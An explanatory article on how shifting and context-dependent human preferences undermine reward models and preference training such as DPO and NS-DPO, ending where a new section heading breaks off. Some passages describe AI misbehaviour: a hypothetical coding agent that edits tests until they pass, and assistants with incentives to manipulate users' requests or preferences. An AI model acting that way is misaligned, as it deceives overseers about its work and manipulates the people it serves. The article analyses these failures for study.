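# Non-stationary and context-dependent preferences in AI utility functions, and the risk of misaligned proxies

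## What it means for preferences to shift, and why a proxy then fails

Non-stationary preferences change over time, and context-dependent preferences differ with the user, the task or the situation. Nearly everybody has both. Yet engineers usually train an artificial intelligence (AI) system to maximize one fixed function that scores outcomes. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object that existing alignment methods represent a person's preferences with a single static function, even though those preferences change, sometimes because of the AI system. A system can therefore score well on that function and still serve its users badly.

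### Preferences, rewards and proxies

A preference ranks one option above another, such as tea above coffee or a short answer above a long one. A utility function, u(x), represents many such rankings by giving each outcome x a number, higher for outcomes preferred by the agent (whoever or whatever is choosing). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, the rankings must not form a cycle, mixing the same third gamble into both must not reverse their ranking, and a tiny change in the probabilities must not flip a strict preference. The agent then chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of u weighted by probability. Only the relative spacing of the numbers matters, so doubling them all or adding ten to each leaves the preferences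 they represent unchanged.

Real people may not satisfy the axioms. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many human preferences are incomplete, because people hold values that they cannot weigh on one scale. They consider a single number per outcome reasonable for narrow decisions such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost, but doubtful for a life as a whole.

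In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a score it receives after each step. The reward function R(s, a, s′) sets the score for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the next H steps, where H is called the horizon. A designer writes the reward function or fits it to data, and it is not guaranteed to match the utility function, which describes what somebody prefers.

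No designer can write a formula for most of what people want from a chatbot, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a function to the judgements. Training then uses this function, called a reward model, in place of the people who gave the judgements. Fitting it requires an assumption about how choices depend on preferences. The usual assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). People choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the best option when β is very large. For two options this gives the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their rewards.

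A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers want, such as a reward model's score, clicks, star ratings or exam marks. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Clicks and usefulness are correlated in ordinary data because most writers are not trying to earn clicks without being useful. A system that searches hard for clicks will find headlines that attract them without being useful, because those clicks are the easiest to get. This can happen even when everybody's preferences stay the same. When preferences shift, a proxy that matched the intention exactly when it was measured can fail a year later, or for the next user, even without such a search.

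### Writing the shift down

If preferences were fixed, a utility function u(x) would be enough. If they depend on context, the function needs a second argument, c, and becomes u(x, c). The context may be the user, since peanut butter is a treat for most children but dangerous for a child with an allergy. It may be the task, because a joke that suits a birthday card may not suit a letter of condolence. It may also be the person's own state. For example, a plate of pancakes is worth more to someone before breakfast than just after it. If preferences change over time, the function becomes u_t(x), the utility function at time t. Someone who liked loud bars at twenty may prefer quiet ones at forty.

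Formally, u_t(x) is u(x, c) with the date as the context c. A designer can collect data for contexts that recur, such as eating breakfast or choosing a birthday card, but a date never recurs, so all the data about a person's preferences come from earlier dates.

With context as an extra argument, the utility function is fixed again, since u(x, c) stays the same and only c changes. In 1977, Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* made a similar approach familiar in economics by holding tastes constant and attributing changes in behaviour to other things, such as the human capital a person has built up. Any shift in preferences can be described this way, but the description settles much less when the agent's action changes the context.

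Suppose a kitchen assistant serves a person one drink each morning for ten mornings. At first, a cup of coffee is worth −1 to her and a cup of tea is worth 1. Two cups of coffee are enough to form a habit, after which coffee is worth 3 and tea is still worth 1. Her context c changes when she forms the habit, but the function u(x, c), which gives the value of drink x in that context, stays the same. If each cup counts at its value on the morning she drinks it, ten coffees total 2 × (−1) + 8 × 3 = 22 and ten teas total 10, so the assistant should serve coffee. If every cup counts at its value to her on the first morning, ten coffees total −10 and ten teas total 10, so the assistant should serve tea. Both sums take their values from u(x, c), but the function doesn't determine which sum to use.

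Carroll and colleagues respond to this objection. They argue that a designer who puts the person's state into the function may read this as an instruction to add up momentary values, which is a contestable choice and the one that favours coffee here. If the designer instead reads it as leaving open whether to add them up, it doesn't solve the problem. The researchers also prove that an ordinary fixed reward function can always express a designer's rule for scoring complete histories, though the proof takes that rule as given. The situation s records the whole history, and the function gives no reward until the last step, when it gives the history's total score.

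Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a practical consequence for an assistant whose reward R(s, c) depends on the user's current instruction c, and which maximises the sum of R across all the instructions it will ever receive. The assistant behaves as the user hoped within each instruction, but it has an incentive to bring about and prolong the contexts that yield the most reward, for example by persuading the user to ask for easier things. They call this a context manipulation incentive.

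### What choices cannot reveal

Somebody still has to assign the values in a utility function, usually based on what people choose. Economists have long known that this evidence has a limit. They define a state as a way the world might turn out, such as rain or dry weather, and call utility state-dependent when the same prize is worth more in one state than in another.

Suppose a person is indifferent between a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it stays dry. At least two explanations fit. The more natural one is that she thinks rain has probability 1/2 and values money equally in both cases, so each ticket is worth 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The other is that she thinks rain has probability 1/3 and values money twice as much in rain, perhaps because she will need a taxi, so the rain ticket is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and the dry ticket is worth 2/3 × 1 = 2/3.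 Offering her more bets would not show which is right. If utility is proportional to money, a bet that pays a dollars in rain and b dollars in dry weather is worth (a + b)/2 under the first explanation and 2(a + b)/3 under the second. The second value is always 4/3 of the first, so both explanations rank all possible bets in the same order.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives a general way to change a person's beliefs and utilities without changing the choices they imply. Her beliefs μ(s) about the states can be replaced with any other beliefs μ̃(s) that give every state some probability, as long as her utility in each state is multiplied by μ(s)/μ̃(s). Choices alone therefore cannot separate beliefs from tastes unless the observer assumes that utility does not depend on the state. Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability makes that assumption, wrote to Robert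 Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

Tsakas's main example shows how much the assumption matters. A man is paralysed and may recover within the year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. An observer who assumes that she values money equally either way will conclude that she thinks he has a 90 percent chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, the same choice implies 75 percent. The error is harmless for predicting her next insurance purchase, since both interpretations predict the same purchases, but it does harm once somebody uses the inferred belief to predict something else, such as whether she will book a holiday for next summer.

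The two readings also imply different choices when the ticket buyer gets new information. If a forecaster she trusts announces a 3/4 chance of rain, she will now give up three dry-weather dollars for one rainy dollar on the equal-value reading, and six on the taxi reading.

Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1974 that no observations could uniquely separate tastes from beliefs. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, replied that this depends on how far one may reasonably restrict behaviour, and based their solution on how people revise their choices when they learn something. But their theory needs more than ordinary choices. A football fan has to compare watching in the stadium in the rain with watching at home on a sunny day, and it is hard to think of a real decision that would offer him both. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues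 that every complete solution must go beyond choices in some such way. He imagines an election expert who expects a candidate to win but loathes him so much that money would mean nothing to her if he did, so her bets would mislead anyone who read them as a forecast.

Tsakas needs only ordinary bets, but he relies on an assumption that no choice can test. He adds a second uncertain event, which he calls a proxy in a sense unrelated to Goodhart's law. The husband joins a drug trial with a 50 percent chance of receiving the drug. Once his health is known, his wife has no reason to care which group he was in, so her bets on the group reveal her beliefs about it. If she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and a 40 percent chance if he does not, she must put his chance of recovery at 25 percent, because only that weighting averages the two figures to 50 percent.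 It follows that she gives him a 10 percent chance of recovering without the drug.

The problem is harder for reward models because the people whose choices they fit also make mistakes. Carroll and colleagues note that a method that treats a weak chess player's moves as deliberate will infer that he is trying to lose. They therefore call what such methods learn a function of the person's "cognitive state", a combination of preferences, beliefs and moods that nobody yet knows how to separate. A user who starts asking for a different diet may have new tastes, or she may have read something false about the old one. In the latter case, it would be odd to say that her preferences have changed, and she needs an assistant to correct the false belief.

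### Who or what has moved

Preference change is called outside drift if the AI system did not cause it, as when tastes change with age, new friends or a recession, and induced change if the system's actions caused it. An observer who sees a user's tastes change while she uses a product cannot tell from that alone which kind occurred, so a definition of induced change needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, which always does nothing. In their Dynamic Reward MDP, a decision model in which the AI's actions can change the person's reward function, a policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of reward functions more or less probable than it would be under inaction.

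Influence in this sense can be welcome. A good maths tutor, for example, makes at least some pupils keener on maths. It is also not always obvious what doing nothing means for a news feed, because the feed has to show something.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) puts both kinds of change into one equation for a simulated population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. A list of numbers, V, represents a user's values. At every step, V changes through random exploration, the pull of the values of people around her, learning from the conditions she lives in, and the assistant's influence. The assistant contributes α(M − V), where M is its estimate of her values and α is the strength of its influence. This term is induced change and the others count as outside drift, although her neighbours' values will carry traces of their own assistants.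 The form of the equation is assumed, not estimated from real users.

The goals that an AI system acts on are distinct from the preferences of the people it serves. Researchers can fit a utility function to a language model's choices much as they would to a person's. The fitted utilities describe behaviour and are not evidence about whether the model wants anything. They may vary with the deployment context, which is the larger task within which the model makes a choice, such as writing a news article. During a long task, an agent may also show goal drift, a gradual departure from its assigned goal. Both kinds of change can occur while the user's preferences stay the same.

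### Four ways for the objective and the intention to come apart

A proxy can be out of date. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant updates its estimate M of the user's values V by the rule M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t), where λ is its learning rate. The following examples ignore the assistant's influence on those values and set λ = 0.1. If the values jump once and then stay constant, about 35 percent of the gap remains after ten steps. If they instead move steadily by v per step, the estimate never catches up, and its lag settles at v/λ, or ten steps' worth of change. A reward model that nobody retrains is the limiting case, λ = 0.

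A proxy can average over differences between people or situations. If 60 percent of users value a short answer at 10 and a long one at 0, and the rest value them the other way round, a function that does not take the user as an input scores short answers at 6 and long ones at 4. Training on these scores produces short answers for everyone, including the 40 percent who value them at 0. More data of the same kind would only make the estimates of these averages more precise.

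The system may have changed the preferences that the proxy measures. After ten mornings of coffee, a survey of the coffee drinker will accurately show that she likes coffee, but it can't show what she would have said if the assistant had served tea. New data can correct an outdated proxy, but they may not help here. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person whose preferences have been shaped by a system may, when asked again, ask to keep them.

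The system's own working goal can also shift. For example, a programming agent might be told to fix a bug without changing the program's tests, then, after hours of failed attempts, edit the tests until they pass. Measuring the user's preferences better would not have prevented this, because the instruction was current, it came from one person for one task, and she has not changed her mind.

These failures can also hide one another. The equations of Tomašev and colleagues show this when the assistant's pull on the user is put back and every other source of change is left out. At each step, the user's preferences move towards the assistant's estimate by a fraction α of the gap between them, and the estimate moves towards the preferences by a fraction λ. With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the gap shrinks by 40 percent a step. An engineer who tracks only the assistant's error will see it fall quickly,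 but three quarters of the fall comes from the user's preferences moving towards the assistant's earlier estimate.

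## Reward models that ignore when, by whom and for what a preference was given

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot using a reward model fitted to human annotators' comparisons of answers. The training includes a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For each comparison, the reward model usually receives a prompt, two answers and the annotator's choice. The developer may also know the date, the annotator's identity and the purpose she had in mind, but the reward model usually doesn't receive this information.

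### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b, for a prompt x, as

p(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer wins 73 percent of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95 percent if it is higher by 3. Developers adjust the neural network r, which computes the reward, to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) over all records, where a is the answer that won. A record adds little to this sum if the network scores the winner far above the loser, and a lot if it scores the loser far above the winner.

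Suppose the data cover a single pair of answers, A and B, where A won k of n comparisons and g is A's reward minus B's. The sum is then −k log σ(g) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(g)). Its derivative, nσ(g) − k, is zero when σ(g) = k/n, so the fitted model reproduces the win rate. If A won 80 of 100 comparisons, g is log 4, or about 1.39.

The fitted model doesn't explain the other 20 comparisons. They may be mistakes, or come from people with different tastes, or date from a different year, but the model treats them all as random noise around one reward function. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that annotators may agree on as few as 65 percent of preference comparisons, and they attribute this to questions that leave out something the answer depends on.

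A single score per answer also forces preferences to be transitive, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, argue that real preferences often form a cycle. This can happen even when each user's ranking is consistent. Suppose that a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score. Huang and colleagues add a second component to the score that can represent such cycles, and report a gain of 1.23 percent on a benchmark of reward models when they build on the small language model Gemma-2B. Their model still can't tell which third a given user belongs to.

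Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly, with a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It relies on a formula for the policy π that RLHF would ideally reach from a starting policy π_ref. For that policy,

r(x, a) = τ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + τ log Z(x),

where τ sets how strongly training penalises moving away from π_ref. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO puts the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts π until the formula fits the records. The chatbot then has an implicit reward function, which leaves out the date, the person and the purpose just as an ordinary reward model does.

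### Adding the date

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from the Dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward also depends on the time step t:

p(a beats b | x, t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t)).

A developer who trains a chatbot at time T wants r(x, a, T), the reward function of the present, but all her records come from earlier steps. The formula itself allows the reward function at one step to be completely unrelated to the one before. Son and colleagues therefore assume that the total amount of change has an upper limit, which makes recent records better evidence about the present than old ones. They fit the present reward function to all the records but multiply each record's contribution by γ^(T−t−1), where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

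L(r) = Σ −γ^(T−t−1) log σ(r(x, a, T) − r(x, b, T)).

Records from the latest step have weight 1, those from the step before have weight γ, and so on. With γ = 0.95 a record loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps. As γ approaches 1 the formula turns back into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Replacing r with DPO's implicit reward gives the loss of Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization, or NS-DPO:

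L(π) = Σ −γ^(T−t−1) log σ(τ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − τ log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))).

The only difference from DPO is the weight, so the method needs a time stamp on each record but hardly any extra computation.

Suppose A beat B in 80 of 100 old comparisons but in only 5 of 25 new ones. An ordinary reward model pools them and gives A a win rate of 85/125, or 68 percent. If the old records are 45 steps older than the new ones and γ = 0.95, each old record has a weight of 0.95^45, or about 0.1. The old records then contribute about 8 wins out of 10 and the new ones 5 out of 25, so A's weighted win rate is about 13/35, or 37 percent. The fitted model then scores B above A, which matches people's current preference.

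The estimate still overstates A's support, which was 20 percent in the new records. Lowering γ to 0.9 would bring the estimate down to 22 percent but give the old data almost no weight. If preferences have not changed, discounting the old data makes the estimate less precise. For instance, if A's true win rate had been 80 percent throughout, the standard error would be 3.6 percentage points for the pooled estimate and 5.8 for the estimate with γ = 0.95.

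Son and colleagues prove a bound that shows the same trade-off for a simple class of policies. The bound limits the shortfall in expected reward compared with the best policy for the present, and it shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. Standard methods that assume fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as many records instead of four. The proof also sets γ from the upper limit on total change, which a developer would have to know in advance.

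### How well discounting works

Son and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, using three datasets they built with 100 time steps each. They treated step 101 as the present and measured reward accuracy, the share of new answer pairs that the trained model's implicit reward ranks correctly.

One dataset simulates gradual drift with survey questions about global issues. For the first 33 steps, the preferences are those of respondents in the United States. They then shift gradually to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and stay there for the last third. NS-DPO reached accuracies above 60 percent, compared with about 55 percent for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to the prompt did not help much. One likely reason is that the model is tested at step 101, which appears in no training example, so it has to extrapolate the trend.

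Another dataset simulates a sudden change by using two existing reward models in place of annotators. PairRM supplies the preferences at first, and ArmoRM replaces it at step 51, 66 or 81. The share of training pairs on which the two models disagree also varies, from 50 to 100 percent. As that share rose, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences, which made up most of the data. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50 percent, which is a modest result because guessing would score 50 percent.

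In the third dataset, the early labels come from a helpfulness score and the late ones from a safety score. After a sudden, recent change, NS-DPO beat the methods that ignore time by as much as 20 percent. With gradual drift, it beat DPO by more than 10 percent. When nothing changed, or when the change affected no more than about 70 percent of the pairs, NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally well. Son and colleagues conclude that using the discount does no harm when a developer is unsure whether preferences have drifted.

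This conclusion depends on a good choice of γ. In their smallest experiment, which used no language model, any value from 0.5 to 0.97 gave an accuracy above 80 percent. But for the helpfulness and safety data, they calculated γ from the step t at which the change occurred, as γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − t). A change at step 80 gives γ = 0.77, and a change at step 50 gives 0.91. People working with real datasets seldom know when preferences changed, or whether they changed all at once.

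The simulated drift also changes who is asked, from American to Brazilian respondents, whereas real drift would mean that the same people, or their successors, had come to think differently. NS-DPO can't distinguish the two. If a company moves its annotation work from one country to another, NS-DPO will discount the first country's preferences as outdated, even though nobody there has changed their mind and the company may still have customers there.

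The greater objection is that the discount gives newer preferences more weight simply because they are newer. This looks sensible in the third dataset, where the labels move from helpfulness to safety. If they moved from safety to helpfulness, the same loss would train safety out of the model. Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important, which is one of several possible views on which moment's preferences should count.

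Newer judgements may not reflect a change in preference. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites evidence that a person's moral judgements fluctuate from one occasion to the next even when conditions are stable. A model that quickly discounts older judgements will follow these fluctuations. Repeated judgements from the same people would help to separate lasting shifts from temporary ones, but a dataset that collects each person's judgements in a single session doesn't include them. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, treats preference drift as a problem of arbitration, in which someone has to decide how far new preference data should override old commitments. The answer may differ between a preferred tone of voice and a safety rule.

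Discounting older preferences is easier to defend within a single conversation. A user who asks for a vegetarian recipe and later asks for fish has usually revised her request. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a decay over time to preference training for such conversations. But even there, some statements should not be discounted, such as a nut allergy mentioned forty messages earlier.

### Forgetting only what has changed

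NS-DPO discounts everything in an old record equally. But someone who used to want short answers and now wants long ones probably still wants them to be true, so evidence that she cares about accuracy should keep its weight. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method meant to forget only the part that has become wrong. The system chooses one of several chatbots' responses to show a user, receives her rating of that response only, and learns to predict her ratings, without retraining the chatbots.

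The system also tracks its confidence about each combination of user and response features. Ordinarily, this confidence only grows. If a user's taste then changes where confidence is very high, the system will keep showing her the wrong responses without trying others. When a prediction error exceeds the running average of that user's errors, PEARL lowers its confidence only along the combination of features that produced the error, in proportion to the square of the error. It also tries more uncertain responses on users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

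Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, and simulated the drift. Under moderate drift, PEARL scored 4 points higher than a system that always shows the response with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as the simpler system. After the shift, errors about helpfulness, factual accuracy and fluency were largest for the users who cared most about those qualities, which explains why stale models do so much damage.

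Prediction errors cannot show why a rating was surprising. The user may have changed or been in a hurry, or the response may have been unusual. PEARL reacts the same way in each case, though its confidence recovers if later predictions are accurate.

In *BECON*, Bui and Huynh (2026) address stated preferences that may be out of date. Suppose a passenger once told her self-driving car to put 80 percent of the weight on comfort and 20 percent on speed. Their system estimates the current weights from recent history and combines them with the stated weights, giving the estimate more influence when the estimate is more certain. If it estimates that comfort now deserves 20 percent, and gives the estimate and the statement equal influence, it will give comfort a weight of 50 percent. Bui and Huynh report improvements over earlier methods on simulated control tasks. None of these tasks involves a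 person who could object to being overruled, and a designer who wants the car to obey its passenger might consider such a correction an error.

### Adding up different people

A reward model may lack other information besides the date of a preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but does not enter the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood, or the month of the year. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps high school students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for students from poor families. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This saves most customers a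 few seconds, but a poorer student who never hears about the grant may be unable to attend college.

Suppose that 51 percent of students prefer answer A, which leaves out the grant, by 1 unit of utility, and the other 49 percent prefer answer B, which explains it, by 10 units. If students always pick the answer they prefer, A wins 51 percent of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it slightly above B, by log(51/49), or about 0.04. If each student's less preferred answer has zero utility, the average utility of A is 0.51 × 1 = 0.51 and that of B is 0.49 × 10 = 4.9. Training will favour A, although its average utility is about a tenth of B's.

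This result depends on the assumption that nobody makes mistakes. If each student instead chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, those who prefer A by 1 unit would pick it only 73 percent of the time, while those who prefer B by 10 would almost never pick A. A would then win 37 percent of the comparisons, and the reward model would correctly score B higher. How consistently people choose shows how much they care, but this information is lost once everyone cares a good deal. With preferences of 5 and 50 units, nearly everyone chooses consistently, and A wins again with 50.7 percent.

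Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare randomly chosen pairs of answers and the data are unlimited, the reward model ranks the answers by their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against all the answers in the pool, where a comparison with itself counts as one half.

The reason is short enough to give here. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's reward is zero, which means that the sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all answers b equals the sum of a's actual win rates against them. The first sum rises whenever r(a) rises. An answer with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher reward. (In practice developers often add a small penalty for large rewards, which doesn't affect the order.)

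The Borda count is an old voting rule with known weaknesses. Suppose that 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons against each rival, whereas B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, an average of 70 percent. The reward model therefore ranks B first, even though most annotators prefer A to B. Without C in the pool, it would rank A first. Two developers with the same annotators could end up with chatbots that behave differently because they sampled different bad answers.

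The same example shows why annotators who know how the company uses their answers, and who care about the result, may have a reason to lie. If the majority pretend to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C falls from 100 to 40 percent and A comes first, which is a better outcome for them.

Pooling is harmless if hidden context only adds noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, as ordinary carelessness might. The learned ranking then agrees with average utility. This agreement fails when the context favours some answers over others, and no method of analysing the comparisons can fix this in general. If the 51 percent preferred A by 10 units of utility and the 49 percent preferred the other answer by 1, every recorded choice would be the same as before, but A would have the higher average utility.

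It is also debatable whether a developer should want average utility. The units of a utility function are arbitrary, so people's choices alone can't show that one student's preference is ten times as strong as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous. They object that developers who pool preferences adopt a voting rule and may not know they had a choice.

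### An experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness

The researchers tested their account on a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Annotators judged half of its comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. A reward model trained on the combined data receives no information about which instruction an annotator was following, so the instruction is the hidden context.

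They trained reward models on each half and on both, then gave them pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers). They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

Some reward models output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version gives a mean and a variance, and another gives probabilities for a set of fixed scores. The spread is meant to show how much an answer's value depends on hidden context, and it does not disappear with more data. A cautious developer can rank answers by a score near the bottom of the range (the 1st percentile) instead of the average.

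| Reward model | Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

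The model trained on both kinds of label scores the harmful response higher in a quarter of cases, although half of its data came from people asked to avoid harm. A detailed answer to a dangerous question is very helpful, and in the pooled score this can outweigh the harm. The range of scores did not reduce the problem by itself (fourth and sixth rows). It helped only when combined with caution, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other.

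The spread of the new models' scores also showed that information was missing. It can be used to calculate r², the share of the variation in utility that the prompt and answer explain. For the version with a mean and variance, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the two combined. A low r² could warn a developer that her annotators are interpreting their instructions in different ways, though it would not identify the interpretations. These tests score pairs of existing responses, so they only suggest how a chatbot trained on the rewards would behave.

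### Reward models that take context as input

A developer who does know the context can give it to the reward model. Pitis and colleagues divide the task into two steps, inferring the context and then scoring the answers in that context, and prove that the total error is at most the sum of the errors in the two steps. Suppose a doctor asks a medical question, and a technical answer is better for her than a plain one by 3 units. With the correct context, the reward model would score the difference at 2.5. If it wrongly infers that she is a patient, it scores the difference at −2, for a total error of 5. Of this, 0.5 comes from the error in scoring answers for doctors and 4.5 from inferring the wrong context.

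To test whether reward models use context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the preferred answer depends on the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. If the context says the essay is for a student's nutrition class, the model should prefer the essay about vitamins, and if the student is preparing for a business competition, it should prefer the one about sales. Each example has a counterpart whose context reverses the preference, so a model that ignores the context can't do better than chance.

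GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly in 90 percent of cases when the context was a short criterion, such as a request for nutritional facts, and in 75 percent when it was a description of the user's situation. A much smaller reward model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 98.5 and 96 percent after training on examples of this kind. These figures overstate its ability because the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. The same training raised the smaller model's accuracy from 68 to 79 percent on a separate benchmark with contexts written by other researchers.

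Reward models can ignore context even when it is given to them. Pitis and colleagues told the models that the user wanted bad answers and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would disagree with the original human preferences most of the time. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, still agreed with them in 72 percent of cases on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The small model with extra training agreed in 52 percent and GPT-4 Turbo in 39 percent.

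Finding out the context may be the harder part. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, which come without context, the specially trained model matched people's choices 77.2 percent of the time. This rose only to 78.1 percent when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, but to 90.9 percent when GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen. The last figure is partly an artefact, because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal it. Still, the difference suggests that an accurate guess about the user improves predictions much more than a merely plausible one.

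Developers can also prepare for contexts they can't identify. *TPO* (2026) trains a chatbot to do reasonably well under the worst shift within certain limits. The shift may be in the mix of user groups, the prompts or the preferences. The paper reports results equal to or better than DPO's in several such settings. This protects a group that was rare in the training data from very poor answers, but a chatbot with no information about who is asking still has to give the doctor and the patient the same answer.

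### Personal reward models and what they cost

In its most extreme form, this approach gives each user a separate reward function. The main difficulty is that a single user provides few comparisons. Pitis and colleagues estimated how many are needed by inventing five user profiles and having GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. Their reward model agreed with these choices 53 percent of the time when it had no information about the user, and 80 percent when it was given the true profile. Agreement was 64 percent with a profile inferred from 2 choices and 76 percent with one inferred from 32.

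Results for individual profiles varied widely around the averages. For one profile, whose tastes ran against the model's usual assumptions, 32 choices raised agreement from 31 to 76 percent, while for another they raised it only from 53 to 61 percent. Real people are also less consistent than a language model playing a role.

Instead of writing a profile, a model can infer a reward function from a few examples of the user's choices, without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that choices alone are not enough to identify the function, and adds the time a person takes to choose. People tend to take longer when two options are close in value to them. In the grant example, students who barely prefer A would hesitate and those who need B would not, so response times would show how strong their preferences are. A model would have to allow for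 other causes of delay, since a slow answer could also come from slow reading or an interruption.

Tastes still change after a system has learned them. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes assistants that keep an explicit memory of each user's preferences and revise it in response to feedback, for example when a user's favourite drink changes. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a similar system for summarising product reviews. It stores weights for how much each user cares about attributes such as durability and price, and adjusts them each time the user rates a summary. In a study with human participants, summaries tailored to a described situation beat generic ones in 69.9 percent of comparisons. This supports tailoring in general, but the tests of whether the system can learn and follow a user's weights over time used simulated feedback.

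Computation is no longer the main drawback of learning each user's preferences separately. PEARL's learning component has about 100,000 parameters, runs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor and leaves the chatbots unchanged. But a system that receives a rating only for the response it shows must sometimes show one that it predicts the user will like less, or it will never detect that her preferences have changed. Each user has to receive these test responses herself, because they measure her own preferences, whereas a company that trains one reward model for everybody can spread them over millions of people.

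Failing to update a personal model can be worse than not having one. In Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's tests, models that did not learn from new ratings after the simulated shift scored 0.480, below the 0.537 expected from choosing responses at random. Discounting old records, as NS-DPO does, worsens the shortage of data. If a user has made 32 choices and each counts 5 percent less than the next, together they carry the weight of 16 new ones.

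Personalisation also requires information that people may not want to give. For a reward model to favour mentioning the Pell Grant to students who may qualify, it needs data on their family's income or an estimate based on what they choose to read. If the estimate is wrong, an eligible student may get an answer that leaves out the grant, and she will not see the one that would have mentioned it.

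Finally, the developer has to decide which preferences a user's profile may change. A profile that says "prefers technical language" should affect the score of an answer about medicine. But if a profile could also say "prefers answers without safety warnings", the harmlessness labels in the experiment above would have no effect for the users who dislike them. A personal reward model fitted only to a user's own choices does not distinguish between these two kinds of preference. Its designers have to add that distinction, and the user's comparisons contain no evidence about which preferences should affect the score.

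## An agent that learns its reward function while acting on it

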